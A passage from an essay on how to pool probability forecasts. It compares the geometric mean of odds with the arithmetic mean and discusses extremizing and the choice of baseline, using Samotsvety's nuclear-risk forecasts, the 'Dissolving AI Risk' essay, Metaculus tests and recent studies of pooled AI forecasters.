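These gaps are small, but gaps for rare events can be large. For example, two forecasters might both put the chance of a nuclear explosion at 10.1%. One gives 10% to an accident and 0.1% to an attack, and the other gives the reverse. Geometric pooling gives 10.1% if the question is only whether there will be an explosion. If the forecasts are pooled over accident, attack and no explosion, the two kinds of explosion together get only 2.2%. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1% either way.

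Dividing the outcomes more finely can also improve the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden describe two experts who have each found strong evidence against a different one of three outcomes. Each gives 0.04% to the outcome they have nearly ruled out and 49.98% to each of the others. Pooling over all three outcomes gives 94.6% to the one that neither expert has ruled out, which is sensible if both are calibrated. Pooling their answers to a yes/no question about that outcome would give only 49.98%, since both would give that probability.

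Sevilla responded to Mennen in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, arguing that the mistake is merging B and C into "not A". We can't summarize evidence as for or against A without knowing how likely B and C were to begin with. A comment on the post illustrates this with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads is evidence against a fair coin if the only alternative is a two-headed one, but evidence for a fair coin if the only alternative is a two-tailed one.

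Mennen answered that the inconsistency arises, more specifically, because the experts disagree about how likely B and C are if A doesn't happen. Pooling over three outcomes takes this disagreement into account, while pooling on the yes/no question ignores it. If the experts agreed on that point, the two calculations would match. Sevilla's explanation shows where the inconsistency enters, but Sevilla left open how to divide up the outcomes. Samotsvety mostly asked yes/no questions, which settles the division by default. But adding up its pooled probabilities for mutually exclusive events may then give a different total from asking directly how likely it is that any of them will happen.

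### The baseline for nuclear war

The choice of mean became part of a disagreement over Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert who had worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms treaty, reviewed the forecast and arrived at a risk roughly ten times higher. Both sides started from the annual risk of 0.38% in Rodríguez's analysis of a US–Russian nuclear exchange. Samotsvety adjusted it downward, while Scoblic raised it to 0.65% because relations between the two countries had become less stable.

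Yagudin and Sempere replied that "best practices" were to use the geometric mean of odds, which gave 0.13%, instead of the arithmetic mean. They thought this could explain a factor of 1.5 to 3 of the difference between the two sides' forecasts of any nuclear casualties. Another factor of about three came from the chance that well-informed people would leave London in time. Scoblic accepted the point about the mean and said it would lower the estimate "a bit." Applying the same proportional increase to the lower baseline would give about 0.22% a year instead of 0.65%.

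But "best practices" was too strong. According to Yagudin and Sempere, the superforecasters in Rodríguez's sample, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave probabilities about a tenth of the experts'. If only one group understood the risk and we couldn't tell which, the arithmetic mean would be the better choice under Sevilla's own distinction. The case for 0.13% depends on treating all the estimates as considered judgments of similar quality.

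The choice matters less for another example Sevilla took from Rodríguez's analysis, in which four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1% and their geometric mean of odds is 0.84%. Sevilla suggested that a gap like this would matter more in a baseline for further updating than in a cost-benefit calculation. A threefold gap would matter in both, because using the lower estimate would also cut the expected harm by two-thirds.

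### The headline figure in "Dissolving AI Risk"

A similar dispute followed *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that Alex Bates entered in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The essay put the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates broke the risk into a chain of steps, combined survey answers for each step into many synthetic forecasts, and took the geometric mean of their odds. A commenter pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%, close to the fund's own starting estimate, which the commenter put at roughly 9% by 2100. The choice of mean therefore largely determined whether the essay disagreed with the fund.

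The commenter argued for the arithmetic mean with another bet. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing it gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would make the bet look like an average loss of $11.

The commenter was still willing to use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's estimates of a single step, but objected to using it again on the resulting range of possible risks. The objection seems right if the synthetic forecasts represent possible worlds, only one of which is ours. Bates describes them that way and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true while the overall probability is close to 10%, because the high-risk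 worlds pull up the average.

Bates defended the geometric mean only weakly and conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer either mean. The essay's main point was that any single number hides the spread of possible risks. Another critic thought the choice of mean was a smaller problem than the assumption that answers to different steps were independent. That critic would have calculated each person's total risk first and then pooled the totals with the geometric mean of odds.

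## Accuracy tests and the case for extremizing

On resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds has usually scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean for human forecasters, but not consistently for AI forecasters. Much of its advantage comes from producing more extreme probabilities, which improves accuracy when the forecasters are too cautious. Extremizing makes the pooled forecast more extreme still by moving it further from a baseline, and for rare events the result depends heavily on which baseline is used.

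### Tests on human forecasters

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing probability with multiple individuals*, found little difference between the two means when 11 groups of four people answered 100 general knowledge questions. But the individual probabilities ran only from 5% to 95%, where the two means are usually close.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared ways of pooling forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median. Some more complex methods beat it, and an extremized version did best. This study was the main evidence behind Sevilla's 2021 recommendation.

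Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's post, then compared the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better.

| | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, weighted by recency | Log, weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
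| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds came first on both scores, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the mean. Even the arithmetic mean, when weighted by recency, beat the unweighted geometric mean of odds. Samotsvety had less to gain from recency weighting because it collected its March 2022 forecasts within five days.

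The plain geometric mean of the probabilities did slightly better still, with recency-weighted scores of 0.114 and 0.368. It gives lower probabilities than the geometric mean of odds, and Metaculus users had tended to overestimate the chance of "yes." When Sevilla reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no," the plain geometric mean did worse than the geometric mean of odds. Its advantage also disappeared when Sevilla later repeated the original test. A pooling rule can therefore score better in a test by offsetting a bias that another group of forecasters may not have.

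A more serious limitation for Samotsvety's purposes is that the Metaculus forecasts run only from 1% to 99%. All seven of the group's October 2022 forecasts for a strike on London were 1% or lower. On the Metaculus scale, each would have been 1%, so every rule would have given the same answer. On the Ukraine question, raising the single 0.1% forecast to 1% would have moved the untrimmed geometric mean of odds from 4.0% to 5.4%, close to the trimmed 5.3%. The comparison is good evidence about ordinary questions with many forecasters, but it provides little evidence about risks far below 1%, where the choice of mean matters most.

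### Why a pooled forecast may be too cautious

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d greater than 1:

extremized log odds = d × pooled log odds

This is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d. With d = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% becomes 89%, 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same.

The usual reason for extremizing is that forecasters hold different pieces of information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two people each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should now put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds, so either mean of their forecasts is also two-thirds. But together they have seen two heads, which makes the correct probability three-quarters. Moving the forecast from two-thirds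 to three-quarters takes an extremizing factor of about 1.6. If they had both seen the same flip, two-thirds would have been correct and there would have been no reason to extremize.

How far to extremize therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the person pooling the forecasts rarely knows. Neyman and Roughgarden look for an extremizing factor that performs as well as possible in the worst case. In their model, you choose a pooling rule, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows to make the rule perform badly. Without some limit on the adversary, no rule can guarantee an improvement over the estimate made before anyone receives private information.

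They require a form of diminishing returns, in which, roughly, each expert's information is worth less when you already know what the others know. The exact condition, which they call projective substitutes, is that when any group of experts predicts another group's estimate, giving both groups one more expert's information must not increase the expected squared error of that prediction.

Under this condition, they move the average away from the baseline:

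extremized estimate = baseline + d × (average − baseline)

For k experts, the factor is:

d = k × (√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts, k, grows. The factor is a compromise between 1, which is best when the experts all know the same thing, and values as high as k, which can be best when their information is entirely separate.

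Neyman and Roughgarden measure success as a share of the improvement over the baseline that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With five experts, choosing one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and extremizing the average guarantees 41%. No rule that ignores the baseline can guarantee more than 36%.

The theorem covers averages of quantities such as economic growth, judged by squared error. Sevilla extended it to probabilities converted to log odds as a reasonable guess. Neyman cautioned that the meaning of a baseline is less clear for log odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. One of the two researchers also suspected that a fixed factor could be improved on, because forecasters who agree closely probably share more information and need less extremizing.

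### How much of the advantage is extremity?

Sevilla tested the idea on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The scores below all use recency weighting.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Arithmetic mean, factor 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, theoretical factor, 50% baseline | 0.111 | 0.351 |
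| Geometric mean of odds, theoretical factor, 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Sevilla chose the factors of 1.60 and 1.55 in hindsight to get close to the best possible log scores on these questions. The theoretical factor did almost exactly as well without tuning, which is the strongest evidence for it here. The 36% baseline did even better, but 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes," which nobody could have known in advance.

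These scores are also relevant to an objection from Mennen, who argued that the geometric mean of odds had won earlier tests only because it gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and the forecasters in those tests were underconfident. (The geometric mean of odds doesn't always give more extreme results. For one forecast of 1% and three of 80%, it gives 47%, while the arithmetic mean gives 60%.) Mennen expected the advantage to disappear once each mean had its own best extremizing factor.

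Extremizing both means removes roughly four-fifths of the geometric mean of odds' advantage. Before extremizing, it leads by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.022 on the log score. With both factors tuned, it leads by 0.001 and 0.005. Sevilla saw the remaining lead on the log score as suggestive evidence for log odds, but acknowledged that the factors were fitted to the same questions used for scoring. For ordinary questions with a well-chosen factor, the choice between the two means seems to matter very little.

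### The case against extremizing

Simon M thought the Metaculus results gave little reason to extremize future forecasts. Unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor would always have improved them in hindsight. By the platform's own measure, Metaculus forecasts had been 22% underconfident before 2020, but only 4% underconfident since. A factor fitted to the whole period would partly correct a problem the community had already fixed.

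Simon M also ran a fairer test, repeatedly choosing the extremizing factor from the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecasts were only marginally more accurate than the median and the ordinary geometric mean of odds. Sevilla had given extremizing about a 70% chance of being more accurate over the next 100 questions, and Simon M offered to bet against it at those odds.

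Simon M also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts. Each person may already have taken the others' information into account, and extremizing would then count it twice.

Too large a factor can also make forecasts less accurate. When Simon M used 2.5 on the recency-weighted forecasts, the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. The risk is greater for unlikely events. Extremizing Samotsvety's 5.3% forecast for nuclear use in Ukraine away from 50% by a factor of √3 lowers it to 0.7%. This improves the log score by 0.05 if Russia doesn't use a nuclear weapon, but worsens it by 2.1, more than 40 times as much, if it does. The change improves the log score on average only if the true probability is below about 2.3%.

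The risk of overfitting was a good reason for Samotsvety not to adopt Sevilla's later, more complex method. The group pooled six to nine forecasts at a time on unusual questions and had no record of similar pools from which to estimate an extremizing factor.

### Choosing a baseline

Extremizing away from 50% assumes that people would give a probability of 50% without any private information. That may be roughly right for a typical Metaculus question, but not for one about a nuclear attack next month.

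Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that makes the odds five times higher. Each arrives at 4.8%, which is also their pooled forecast. Together, their evidence makes the odds 25 times higher, so the correct answer is about 20%. Extremizing the pool away from 50% by a factor of √3 would give 0.6%, a move in the wrong direction. Extremizing it away from 1% by a factor of 2 gives the correct 20%.

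The same choice determines how the 5.3% Ukraine forecast changes. The table uses both the theoretical factor for the five forecasts left after trimming and the value that factor approaches as the group grows.

| Baseline | Factor 1.53 | Factor √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 52% |

With a factor of √3, the result is lower than all five forecasts in the pool if the baseline is 50%, and higher than all five if it is 1%. By comparison, using the arithmetic mean of the forecasts instead of the geometric mean of their odds would only change the answer from 5.3% to 6.0%.

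The difference is even larger for the March 2022 forecast of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia within a month, which the group put at 0.067%. One of Sempere's models started from the 69 years since 1953 without such a war. A standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives 0.12% a month, which Sempere halved because the formula tends to overestimate. Extremizing the group's 0.067% away from that 0.06% baseline with a factor of √3 gives 0.07%, while extremizing it away from 50% gives 0.0003%, more than 200 times lower.

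In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) also argue for extremizing away from the average outcome rather than from a fixed midpoint. But that average is hard to estimate for a new kind of event. Sevilla hesitated to recommend a historical baseline without good evidence that the rate of "yes" outcomes was fairly stable. A commenter suggested using an earlier pooled forecast on the same question, or using the answer of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject as the baseline for the experts.

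Some of Samotsvety's members found it more elegant to pool each forecaster's deviation from a base rate, though the group noted that this method had been tested less. If you average the deviations in log odds and add the base rate back, you get the ordinary geometric mean of odds. The base rate changes the answer only if you also multiply the average deviation by a factor, as extremizing does.

### Pooling forecasts from AI systems

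Recent studies of AI forecasters don't consistently favor either mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data, a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182. The arithmetic mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, 0.1142. Trimming made almost no difference, but this is a weak test of Samotsvety's rule because the study used the arithmetic mean and the Brier score, which are both less sensitive to extremely low forecasts.

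Extremizing helped much more. With a fixed factor of √3, the arithmetic mean scored 0.1076 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.1085. The first score is the same as the one reported for the complete system, which also uses a supervising model to resolve disagreements, so the difference between the two scores may reflect more than the choice of mean. A correction fitted to a different set of questions scored 0.1104, a smaller improvement than the fixed factor gave.

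The same study has the closest evidence on groups like Samotsvety. ForecastBench includes answers from superforecasters, with an average of eight per question. The best extremizing factor for their forecasts would have been 1.72, close to √3. This factor was also chosen in hindsight, but it suggests that small groups of skilled forecasters can be too cautious as well. The superforecasters' median scored slightly better than their arithmetic mean, 0.1110 against 0.1123. For the general public the gap was wider, 0.1450 against 0.1586.

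In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested one AI forecaster on 400 ForecastBench questions. Averaging the log odds from up to five runs was slightly more accurate than averaging the probabilities. Recalibrating the forecasts, which can include extremizing them, did not clearly improve accuracy overall with the main model, although early results with another model had shown small gains. An extremizing factor that helps one AI system may therefore not help another.

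Adding more AI forecasts doesn't necessarily add much information either. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models make closely correlated predictions. With five forecasts per question, the best combination used four different models, including one fine-tuned for forecasting. The argument from private information implies that a group of similar models should need less extremizing than the same number of people who researched the question separately. If extremizing still helps with repeated runs of one model, the more likely reason is that the model is too cautious.

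The geometric mean of odds did worse than both the arithmetic mean and the median in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which pooled forecasts from 15 language models without internet access. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. Answering 50% every time would have beaten all three, with a score of 0.25. The models were confident and often wrong, so a rule that produces more extreme forecasts was likely to do badly. A logistic regression that used 160 earlier questions to learn how to weight the models scored 0.241. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast.

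*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match a stronger one. It compared the Brier scores of 1,121 pairs on ForecastBench with that of the best single model in each pair's group.

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its score or better |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 30.8% |
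| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 33.5% |
| Probabilities with learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| Log odds with learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% |

With equal weights, neither mean was clearly better. With weights learned from other questions, combining probabilities did much better than combining log odds. One possible reason is that the learned weights didn't have to add up to 1. On the probability scale, weights that add up to less than 1 lower every forecast, which corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". On the log-odds scale, when two models give the same forecast, the same weights move it toward 50%, raising low forecasts and lowering high ones. As with the plain geometric mean on Metaculus, the more accurate rule may have been the one that best offset the forecasters' bias.
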